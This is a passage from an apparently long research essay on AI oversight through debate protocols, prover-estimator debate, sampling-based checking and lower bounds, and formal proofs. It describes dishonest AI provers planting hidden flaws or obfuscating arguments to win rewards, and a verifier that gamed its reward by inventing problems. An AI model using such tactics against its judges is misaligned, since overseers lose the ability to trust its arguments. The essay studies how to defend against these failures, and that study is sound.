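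Matrix multiplication also shows how a formal proof helps a judge. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2. A layperson could not choose between Sun's claim and OpenAI's lower bound by reading the manuscripts. But anyone can see whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof, and the part of OpenAI's lower bound that Lean has checked rules out a division-free method with an exponent of 2. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's other result from that day, on the number of operations a Fourier transform needs, also has a machine-checked proof.

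Outside mathematics, it is much harder to state correctly what needs to be proved. Suppose engineers want proof that a program sorts a list of customers, and they specify that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. They can fix this by requiring the output to contain the same customers as the input. But for a large software change, the full list of requirements could be as long as the code, and omissions from it could be as hard to spot as bugs.

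Some claims have no formal version. Nobody has defined a clear methodological flaw in a study, or a contract clause that a court would find unfair, in a way that a kernel could check. An AI system may also have good reasons to believe a mathematical conjecture without a proof, as mathematicians often do, and then Lean has nothing to check.

### AI proofs without a formal version

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others.

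thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. This is what we would expect if formal checking works, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the three share one error, and an error occurring at random would have been among the unformalized results 58% of the time anyway. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a wrong sign.

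Errors like this one are hard for people to find. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes AI proofs from an earlier test that had a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Poor writing makes errors even harder to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read one of the October papers, on a favourite problem of his, and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have rejected it outright.

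STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule may well improve the papers, but it does not test whether a proof is right. Voevodsky could have given an excellent talk on his false theorem, while Alpöge, who says he does not yet understand all the arguments in his proof, might struggle to explain it even though it is correct.

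AI models can also check proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. Li and colleagues describe this as a debate-like form of training, since one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. As in doubly-efficient debate, the proof is available in full and the meta-verifier only has to assess specific objections.

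With this training, the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores itself, and they measure whether the objections are sound, not how often a flawed proof passes. In a more independent test, human experts graded the system's best proofs for 24 competition problems and found 20 problems completely solved. The proofs for those 20 had all passed 64 out of 64 checks by the system. A judge would instead need to know how often a proof that passes all 64 checks is wrong. Even if 20 such proofs were all correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

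Repeated checks help most with flaws that are fairly easy to see. If a single check has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent checks will all miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will all miss it 53% of the time, and at 0.1%, 94% of the time. The checks also come from the same model, so they may tend to miss the same flaws.

This matters because Shao and colleagues' automated procedure for labeling new training proofs gives a proof full marks when no check finds a legitimate problem. The procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' labels in spot checks. Giving full marks when no problem is found is reasonable for competition problems, where the model can read the whole proof many times. But it is also the rule from Barnes and colleagues' 2019 framework, under which obfuscated arguments do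 well.

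## Can a protocol defeat a hidden flaw without finding it?

In most debate protocols, a challenger who knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where has no winning move. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, to give such a challenger a winning move. One debater, the prover, states an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover earns most of its possible reward by pointing out errors in these probabilities, so a prover who doesn't know where its own argument fails can point out few errors.

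Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer would expect it to be full of bugs but couldn't say exactly where they are, and the programmer probably couldn't either. In an ordinary debate, the reviewer has to pick a line and may well pick one without a bug. An estimator can instead assign a very high probability to the function having a bug and a low probability to any given line having one.

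### How the rewards work

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper to correct an error in the main theorem of the first version. In the revision, the rewards depend on a single number, ρ, which the designers choose in advance and which limits how fragile an honest argument may be. With r = 1/ρ and d levels of splitting, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. A random draw then comes out "true" with that probability. If the draw agrees with the prover, the prover earns r<sup>d+1</sup>.
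2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on which of the others are true. A random draw from these estimates marks every subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance turns the marks into a verdict on the current claim.
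4. The prover gains or loses depending on whether the verdict fits what it said in step 2.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.
6. After d rounds of this, the prover says once more whether the estimate is too low or too high, and a human judges the remaining claim.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. In round k, counting down from d to 0, the prover receives

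r<sup>k</sup> · a · (z − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and z is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The value of a is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right".

Until the last round, the protocol tests whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 20% chance of being true and the prover called that too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, the prover gains half of r<sup>k</sup> on average. If they imply 10%, it loses a tenth of r<sup>k</sup> on average.

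Since r is less than 1 and k counts down, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, the opening reward is 1/2,048, while the human's verdict is worth up to 1. (Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post describes a similar scheme but counts the rounds upwards, so its ratio is greater than 2.)

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

In a debate with ρ = 2 and only one level of splitting, the opening is worth 1/4, the consistency test up to 1/2 and the human's verdict up to 1. Suppose the prover asserts something false and supports it with ten subclaims that must all be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which.

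The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each of the ten subclaims 90%, and it states that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover gets nothing from the opening, because it said "true" and the draw comes out "false". It gets nothing from the consistency test either, because the estimates are consistent. It then has to pick a subclaim for the human to judge. If it says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it says "too high".

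If the prover had admitted that the main claim was false, it would have earned 1/4 at the opening. So the prover gains nothing by lying, even though nobody found the flaw.

Adding levels doesn't help the prover if it keeps obfuscating. Suppose it splits the chosen subclaim into ten more in the same way. Each of these has a 1% chance of being false, so the estimator gives it a 99% chance of being true and is usually off by only 0.01. In the counting debate, a shrinking error like this helped the dishonest side. Here the prover's reward is only as large as the estimator's error, so it shrinks too.

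### Estimates that the prover can't beat

A prover that calls an estimate too low is in effect betting against it. It can gain from such bets only if it knows something the estimates leave out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore look for estimates that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. Suppose the prover sees either the true answers to the subclaims or answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. If no test it could run distinguishes the two by more than a small margin δ, averaged over many questions, the prover can't gain much more than δ from its bets.

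This is much easier than knowing the answers. In the factoring example, the estimator only needs to give each interval a probability that fits what is known about how people choose the primes for numbers like RSA-2048. It doesn't need to find a factor. A prover that also can't factor the number can't do better.

To prove that such estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start by giving equal probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. If the prover has a test that can tell these estimates from the true answers, they adjust the estimates to reduce the difference, then look for another such test. A standard result about online gradient descent, a method of improving a guess in small steps, limits the number of adjustments needed. The limit depends on δ and the number of subclaims in each split, but not on how hard it is to find the true answers.

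However, each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody can compute in a reasonable time, so, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, their algorithm cannot be run. They proved that a good estimator exists and is fairly small compared with the prover, but developers would still have to find it by training, and the proof does not guarantee that training will succeed.

### What the theorem guarantees

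The theorem has two halves. Completeness covers a prover that can answer every subclaim in its argument tree and has an argument that meets the limit ρ. Such a prover can secure an average payoff of at least

1 / ρ<sup>d+1</sup>

however much computation the estimator has. For soundness, take any prover, honest or not. Some estimator can hold its average payoff below

(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

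where η is an error that more computation can reduce. A prover that is right on 80% of questions thus earns at most about 80% of what an honest one can secure. It follows that if all but a small fraction ε of questions have suitable arguments, and both sides play almost as well as they can, the prover answers correctly on more than 1 − 5ε of them. With an ε of 1%, that is more than 95%.

The estimator needs an amount of computation on the order of

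q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² / η²

where n is the length of the question. Suppose there are ten levels of ten subclaims each and ρ = 2. Honesty is then worth 1/2,048, so η has to be much smaller than that. If η is 5% of it, the formula gives about 10<sup>21</sup> times the length of the question. The whole argument has only 10<sup>10</sup> leaves, so it would be cheaper to check them all. The advantage lies in the growth rates, since another level multiplies the number of leaves by ten but the estimator's work by only about four. This is an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need far less, but the theorem alone doesn't promise a saving for arguments of realistic size.

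The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In the example with ten subclaims, the lying prover comes out slightly ahead in nine debates out of ten. Anyone looking at one of those debates would see a claim that held up and an estimator that had given it slightly too low a probability. Payoffs can therefore steer training towards honest answers without showing whether a particular answer is true.

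Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the average payoff to check whether training has worked, because it should reach a known threshold if the prover is honest and has suitable arguments. If the payoff falls short, the prover may be lying, or it may be honest but have only fragile arguments. A high payoff is reassuring only if the estimator is good, since a dishonest prover could also do well against a poor one.

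The order in which the two sides adapt matters too. The theorem guarantees that each prover strategy has an estimator that can deal with it, but a different prover may require a different estimator. Game theorists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. The successor protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 removes both limits, because it works on each individual question and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

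All of this assumes the human's verdicts are right. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable and claims with a positive tone as probable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks among them, so it can steer the debate towards such mistakes. An estimator that tells the truth then loses when the human gives the wrong verdict. If it predicts the human's ratings instead, it loses the consistency tests, because those ratings are inconsistent with each other. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He was particularly concerned about plans to use such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, since people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

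### Why a true argument can lose

The completeness half requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim only a little. In the first version of the paper, an argument was stable if errors below ε in the subclaims changed the main claim's probability by less than λε, with λ below 1, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. Barnes pointed out that this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

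The revised definition allows errors to grow by no more than a factor of ρ. If the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, its probability for the main claim must be within ρε, whatever connection the estimator assumes between the errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest ρ for which an argument passes is its fractional block sensitivity, a number from the theory of how many questions are needed to check a result. When all q subclaims are true and equally important, and at least m of them would have to be false to overturn the main claim, this ρ is q/m. An argument with ten subclaims that survives unless five fail has a ρ of 2, while a conjunctive argument with 20 steps has a ρ of 20.

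Stability matters because the estimator may lie too. Suppose it gives a true claim a probability of 0, an error of 1. To pass the consistency test, its estimates for the subclaims must also imply 0. If the argument has a ρ of 2, at least one of those estimates must be off by 1/2 or more, and the prover picks that one. At each level the error halves while the stakes double, so the estimator loses as much at the end as it would have lost in the first round, which is more than it gained at the opening, where the stakes were lower.

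This reasoning fails for a conjunctive argument of 20 true steps. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 95% and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion gets 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The estimator can also assume that exactly one step is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each step still gets 95%, but the conclusion gets 0. The estimator is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 5 percentage points off on any step, so the prover can win back very little.

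The table compares three arguments in a debate with one split and ρ = 2. In each case, the prover says the main claim is true.

| Argument | The estimator's probabilities | Prover's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All ten subclaims are true, and the claim survives unless five fail | 100% for the claim and every subclaim | 0.25 |
| All 20 steps are true, and all are needed | 0% for the claim, 95% for each step | 0.05 |
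| One of 20 steps is false, and all are needed | 0% for the claim, 95% for each step | 0 |

The first argument is stable, so the estimator would lose more by giving false probabilities. The other two are a fragile honest argument and an obfuscated one, and the estimator gives the same probabilities for both. The prover gains 0.05 every time with the honest argument and 19 times out of 20 with the obfuscated one. So the two usually look identical in a single debate, as they did to Barnes and Christiano's judge. Because the estimator's objective is to minimize the prover's gain, training pushes it to deny the true claim as well.

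The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments by denying a worthwhile reward to fragile arguments in general, including true ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that stability must be assumed for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe. They compare stable subclaims to pieces of evidence, where the conclusion holds as long as enough of the pieces do. When scientists combine many studies, they often apply a similar standard by dropping each study in turn to see whether the overall conclusion changes.

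The designers could let the 20-step argument through by setting ρ to 20. The estimator would then tell the truth, because it would lose 1/20 by lying and only 1/400 by being truthful. But the prover would gain only 1/400 from honesty, instead of 1/4. To stop dishonest provers from gaining as much, the estimator would have to be 100 times more precise, which would take 10,000 times as much computation under the theorem's formula.

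The value of honesty still shrinks as the number of steps grows, even if the prover splits the argument into smaller pieces. If the prover divides a chain of 1,000 steps in half ten times, each division has a ρ of only 2, but the value of honesty halves at every level and ends up at 1/2,048.

### Did the protocol solve the original problem?

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims. She found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the next version would have a new title, but it has stayed the same.

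Jacob Pfau asked why she thought so and suggested two reasons. She might have known all along that obfuscated arguments were only a problem for completeness, in which case the result would surprise her less than it would most people who knew about the problem. Or she might think that refuting a dishonest argument is still too inefficient, and that proving a small estimator exists is too weak a result to matter in practice.

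Barnes confirmed the first reason, saying she had always thought of the problem as one of completeness. The 2020 post is about how to distinguish some honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and it doesn't rule out that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also didn't think the protocol solved the examples in that post.

Her own physics debates support her point. If every node in the honest tree for "Switch" has to hold, an estimator could treat that tree the same way as the 20-step argument.

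But the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments. A judge who rejected everything too long to check would also reject long arguments with plenty of evidence behind each conclusion. Under prover-estimator debate, a prover can win with such an argument, so the result depends on how easily a few errors could overturn it. Barnes added that length still plays a part, because a more stable argument may also have to be longer. In her view, the important factor is how quickly the debaters gain evidence about who is lying as they work through the tree.

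How much this helps depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, a question Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open. They show that enough independent evidence for each human judgement would suffice, because one can take a majority vote over the evidence.

The argument must be stable, and the prover must also know the answers to its own subclaims. Irving explained that without this second condition, a prover could cheat by using some well-known algebra to recode a problem so that there is always plenty of independent evidence. The recoded argument would be very stable, but the prover might not know whether its parts were true.

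Pfau's second suggestion is still a serious worry, though it wasn't Barnes's main point. The safety half of the theorem relies on an estimator that nobody knows how to build. If training produces a worse estimator, obfuscated arguments could earn rewards again.

### When only the prover knows the flaw

The estimator's honest uncertainty protects it only if the prover is just as uncertain. The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't.

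Suppose that, in the earlier example of a false claim with ten subclaims, the prover deliberately made the seventh subclaim false. The estimator still gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks the seventh, says that 90% is too high, and gets a reward of 0.9 when the human finds it false. An honest answer would have received 0.25. Even though the prover exposes the flaw in its own argument, training with this reward would teach it to give false answers and plant flaws in the arguments for them.

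Irving replied that he and his co-authors had assumed the two debaters were similar models with the same heuristics. When Gurkenglas said the paper didn't mention this assumption, Irving agreed that they had failed to spell it out, having taken it for granted for years. In the paper's mathematics, the assumption appears as a set of functions that both sides can call. The estimator can even use the prover's strategy at every step of its calculation, so it can work out anything the prover could from the same information.

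That doesn't cover a secret the prover generated at random, such as two primes. Irving thought that a prover couldn't hide even this from a similar model that could attend to its thoughts or context. But the two models have to be similar, so developers couldn't safely use an older, weaker model that they trust as the estimator for a new one. They would also need to ensure that the notes or activations they show the estimator contain the information the prover really has.

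### A first attempt with language models

In June 2026, Guan and Hou at Harvard published what they describe as the first full implementation. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages that are often several thousand words long. They used GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 in place of the human judge, taking a majority vote over several checks of each final claim.

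Guan and Hou followed the leader-follower idea by updating the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth. They rewarded the prover for reaching correct answers and for making subclaims on which the estimator's probabilities were inaccurate. They trained the estimator to match the judge's labels, using the squared difference between its probability and the label as the loss. In the theory, the estimator is instead trained to beat the prover.

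Neither the prover nor the estimator learned its role reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level of that debate, even though it had the passage in its prompt.

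Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't necessarily produce good behaviour in training, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their results don't rule out scale as the whole explanation. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and training it for 120 rounds took four days. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that could respond to the protocol's incentives would behave.

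The estimator's failure is more worrying. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the estimator improves by comparing its estimates with the true answers, which nobody would have for really hard questions. Guan and Hou's estimator received labels from much stronger models and still didn't learn to give good probabilities. Larger models may well learn to, but they would have to do it without such labels.

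The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and they kept the argument trees shallow to save computation. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate, and only then testing deep trees with hidden flaws. No such test of prover-estimator debate seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

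## How much checking does any protocol need?

Prover-estimator debate defeats obfuscated arguments by not rewarding fragile arguments, whether true or false. A better protocol might accept the true ones. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved that accepting them takes about as much work as checking every leaf of the argument tree when the argument is conjunctive, if asking people is the protocol's only way to learn their judgments. They also designed a simpler protocol for stable arguments that is close to the best possible. Both results use fractional block sensitivity, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had shown to be the smallest ρ for which an argument counts as stable.

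### Counting the ways to overturn a claim

A claimant lists 12 papers on some question, says that eight of them support its claim, and lets the majority decide. If the claim is false, at most six of the papers support it, so the claimant is wrong about at least two of the eight. A challenger who can't judge any of the papers can still pick one of the eight at random, and if the claim is false, there is at least a 1/4 chance that the claimant got that paper wrong. The fractional block sensitivity is 4, the inverse of this minimum chance.

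In the earlier example, 50 of the 99 papers are in favour. A random pick among those 50 might find the one bad paper only once in 50 tries, so the number is 50.

| What the claimant says | Errors that would overturn it | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 papers support the claim, and the majority decides | 2 of the 8 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and the majority decides | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
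| All n steps of a conjunctive argument hold | 1 of the n | n |
| A conjunctive argument fails at one particular step | That step | 1 |

The last row describes a debater who knows where the flaw is. The judge only has to look at the step it names.

For the general definition, call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing the claimant's answers to all of them would reverse the verdict on the main claim. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution to this problem:

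maximize Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where for every subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1

With whole-number weights, this would count the non-overlapping ways to overturn the claim. Fractional weights let the blocks overlap. Among the eight supporting papers, every pair is a sensitive block. There are 28 pairs and each paper belongs to seven, so each pair can have a weight of 1/7, for a total of 4.

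Mathematicians call this kind of problem a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, its dual. Here the dual puts a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more on each subclaim:

minimize Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>, where for every sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1

A weight of 1/2 on each of the eight papers satisfies this, because any block that overturns the majority contains at least two of them. The total is again 4. The two solutions always have the same total, by a standard theorem.

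The challenger should choose what to check in proportion to the dual weights. Suppose the claim about the 12 papers also depends on a definition, and a wrong definition would overturn it regardless of what was found in the papers. The definition is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, while each of the eight supporting papers keeps its weight of 1/2, so the weights total 5. The challenger should check the definition one time in five and each supporting paper one time in ten. If it chose evenly among the nine items, it would catch a false definition only one time in nine.

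### A challenger who only has to sample

Li and colleagues' protocol uses these weights directly:

1. The claimant says whether the main claim is true.
2. It splits the current claim into q subclaims and says which of them are true. If these answers don't imply what it said about the current claim, it loses.
3. The challenger solves the dual program. If the total weight is above a limit ρ, the claimant loses because its argument is too fragile.
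4. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
5. After d splits, a human judges the remaining claim. The claimant wins if its answer agrees with the human's.

The challenger can't dismiss a sound argument just by calling it fragile, since anyone can redo the calculation in step 3. An honest claimant therefore always wins if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and every split stays within the limit.

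Now suppose that the claimant gives a wrong answer about the current claim. Let B be the set of subclaims it also answers wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers to every subclaim would have implied the correct verdict. Correcting the answers in B would reverse the verdict, so B is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. The challenger thus has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim from B, in which case the claimant is again defending a wrong answer, one level further down. If this happens at all d levels, the human rules against the claimant. A lie about the main claim therefore loses the debate with a probability of at least

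(1/ρ)<sup>d</sup> = ρ<sup>−d</sup>

This is a small number, but an honest claimant never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 3,070 debates catch it 95% of the time. If each split has ten subclaims, the tree has ten billion leaves, but the claimant answers only 100 subclaims per debate, or about 307,000 in all. The theorem about prover-estimator debate guaranteed no saving for a tree of this size.

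Rejecting a claim after one loss requires very reliable verdicts at the leaves. If raters rejected one true leaf in 100 at random, an honest claimant would lose about 31 of the 3,070 debates. A liar might lose only about three more, a difference that chance could easily hide. Having five independent raters judge the leaf in each debate and taking the majority verdict would remove nearly all of these errors, but it would require about 15,000 ratings.

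| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the opponent does | Gives each subclaim a probability | Draws a subclaim at random |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over many questions | On every single question |
| How the opponent should play | In a way that depends on the prover's strategy | By the same recipe against every claimant |
| What happens to a fragile honest argument | It earns too little to be worth making | It loses at once |

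Honesty is a dominant strategy in the new protocol, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable than in a leader-follower game. But the two protocols handle exactly the same problems, and neither helps a claimant whose only argument is fragile.

### What any checker has to pay

Designers could raise the limit ρ to admit fragile arguments. A conjunctive argument with four levels and ten subclaims in each split has 10,000 leaves, all of which must be true. To admit it, the designers would have to set ρ to 10. A debate might then catch a lie only once in 10,000 tries, in which case debate would save the judge no work compared with checking every leaf.

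Li and colleagues proved that no other way of checking the argument would do much better. They treat the judge and an honest challenger as a single checker and give it every advantage they can. The checker sees the whole argument tree, can question the claimant as much as it likes and has unlimited time to calculate. But it can put at most m questions to human judgement. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, there is a way to change the human answers at some leaves that reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most

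m · ρ<sup>−d</sup>

For the conjunctive argument, the proof is short. The checker spreads m questions over 10,000 leaves, so there must be a leaf that it asks about with probability at most m/10,000. Suppose that leaf is false and all the others are true. Unless the checker asks about that leaf, it gets the same answers as it would if every leaf were true. The claimant can also say exactly what it would have said if the argument were sound, so the checker has no basis for a different verdict.

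In other arguments, overturning the claim may take several false leaves. The linear program shows that each split has a sensitive block that receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions. Each subclaim in that block has its own sensitive block, which receives at most 1/ρ of the questions on that subclaim. After d levels, the leaves in these blocks together receive at most ρ<sup>−d</sup> of all the questions but are enough to reverse the main claim.

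With 100 questions, the checker's advantage on the conjunctive argument is at most 1%. If it accepts the sound argument 95% of the time, there is a flawed version that it accepts at least 94% of the time. To judge both the sound and flawed versions correctly with probability c, it needs at least (2c − 1) · ρ<sup>d</sup> questions, which is 9,000 for 95% reliability and 9,800 for 99%. The figures are much the same for a judge who checks steps at random. The theorem applies these limits to every other way of choosing questions, including any amount of cross-examination.

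The count of questions includes the challenger's predictions of what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, a person looks at only one step, but the challenger first has to predict the human verdict on all 10,000. So the bound means that people or machines have to go through nearly all of the leaves, not that people have to answer 9,000 questions themselves. An AI system can easily do that for 10,000 leaves, but a tree with 20 levels instead of four would have 10<sup>20</sup>.

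### What the bound takes for granted

The theorem requires every leaf to be a different question. If all ten leaves of a conjunctive argument are the same question, one answer settles them all. Real arguments often reuse premises. A software change with a million steps might repeatedly call the same few hundred library functions, and the amount of checking those calls require would depend on the number of functions rather than the number of calls.

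It also concerns one particular tree. A claimant with a fragile argument might find a less fragile one for the same conclusion, which would need correspondingly less checking.

The checker's ignorance is a stronger assumption. In the proof, a single leaf can change from true to false while every other human answer stays the same, and the checker has no idea which leaf it is. People who know a subject are rarely in that position. If a date function in a program were off by a day, an engineer would expect wrong invoices, missed reminders and failed tests. Seeing none of these, the engineer could rule out the error without examining the function. Debaters with enough knowledge of this kind might check a fragile argument with far fewer questions than the bound requires. Li and colleagues leave open how a protocol could use this knowledge.

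Finally, the theorem treats human judgement as a black box, which the checker can query but not look inside. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists will have to relax it to make further progress on debate.

### Proofs in which one flaw shows almost everywhere

For ordinary computations, theorists have known since the early 1990s how to check a long conjunctive argument by looking at only a few places. The claimant writes the argument as a probabilistically checkable proof, which is encoded so that any flaw spreads over the whole text.

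Take an argument with three steps and mark each step 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If only the third is wrong, the marks are 0, 0 and 1. The curve

E(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) / 2

passes through these marks at x = 1, 2 and 3. At x = 4 its value is 3, at x = 5 it is 6, and at x = 10 it is 36. It is zero only at 1 and 2. If all three steps had been right, the curve would have been zero everywhere. Someone who checks one of the three steps at random finds the flaw a third of the time, but someone who looks at the curve anywhere beyond the third step always finds it.

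The same method works for 1,000 steps. The curve through the marks is a polynomial of degree at most 999, so it is zero in at most 999 places unless it is zero everywhere. Practical schemes keep the numbers small by using only remainders after division by a large prime. With a billion positions to choose from, a check at a random position has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the flaw.

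The checker still needs to know the curve's real value at the position it picks, and that value depends on all 1,000 marks. In an ordinary computation, the checker can use formulas in which "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These give the usual results for 0 and 1, but they also work for other numbers, such as x = 3 and y = 5. The claimant states values of the curve, and the checker uses the formulas to test whether they are consistent with each other, then does one small calculation itself at the end. In 1992, Adi Shamir used this idea to prove that a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches with two unlimited debaters. Theorists call such a conversation an interactive proof.

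Human judgement has no such formula. A person can judge whether the second step of an argument is right, but can't judge step 10 of a three-step argument. Li and colleagues write that someone would essentially have to read the code that implements human judgement, and they find it implausible that anyone could.

A result relativizes if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. The PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes, unlike Shamir's theorem, because its proof treats the judge H as a black box, so H could be a person. UK AISI's alignment team holds that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to matter for AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, and an exception would be welcome, since methods that don't relativize are often more powerful.

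UK AISI also asks whether results on interactive proofs with several provers could help with its open problem of bringing back counterarguments. The best-known results also turn computations into polynomials, so they would have to be adapted first.

### One prover and no opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, kept the black box but removed the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box being right, and the answers follow no pattern, the judge has to check them all.

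Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for these, the prover first lists every question the computation needs humans to answer, along with the answers. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this list, so that it can't change an entry later. It then proves that the list leads to the claimed result, using existing cryptographic methods for ordinary computations. Finally, the judge picks some entries at random and asks people whether those answers are right.

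If a computation still gives the correct result when up to 1% of the answers in its list are wrong, checking 299 random entries is enough. If more than 1% are wrong, the sample will include a wrong answer at least 95% of the time. The number of entries needed doesn't depend on the length of the list. However, the prover must carry out the whole computation beforehand, which a debate that follows one path doesn't require.

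This helps little with fragile arguments, as one of their motivating examples shows. An AI system drafts a long legal contract, and someone has to verify that every passage is correct. That claim is conjunctive, so one bad clause makes it false. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, can make many tasks robust. But if five people check each of 1,000 clauses, three wrong answers out of 5,000 could still hide a bad clause. A random sample would need about 3,160 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. Asking one person about each clause would take less work.

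Their other protocol doesn't require robustness and asks the black box only one question. But it works only if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, so that the box can also answer questions at positions in between. The owner of a database can calculate such a polynomial from the entries. Chen and colleagues see this as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

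One way to open the box is to use a neural network that has learned to predict human verdicts, since it is an ordinary program whose code is available. The claimant could in principle prove that the network accepts all 10,000 leaves, and the judge could check the proof without looking at any of them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) mentions existing methods for proving what a large language model has computed. But the proof would only cover the network's verdicts, and a dishonest claimant could succeed by finding a single false step that the network accepts. The claimant would also have to run the network on every leaf, which is infeasible for a tree with 10<sup>20</sup> leaves.

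### What does the opponent contribute?

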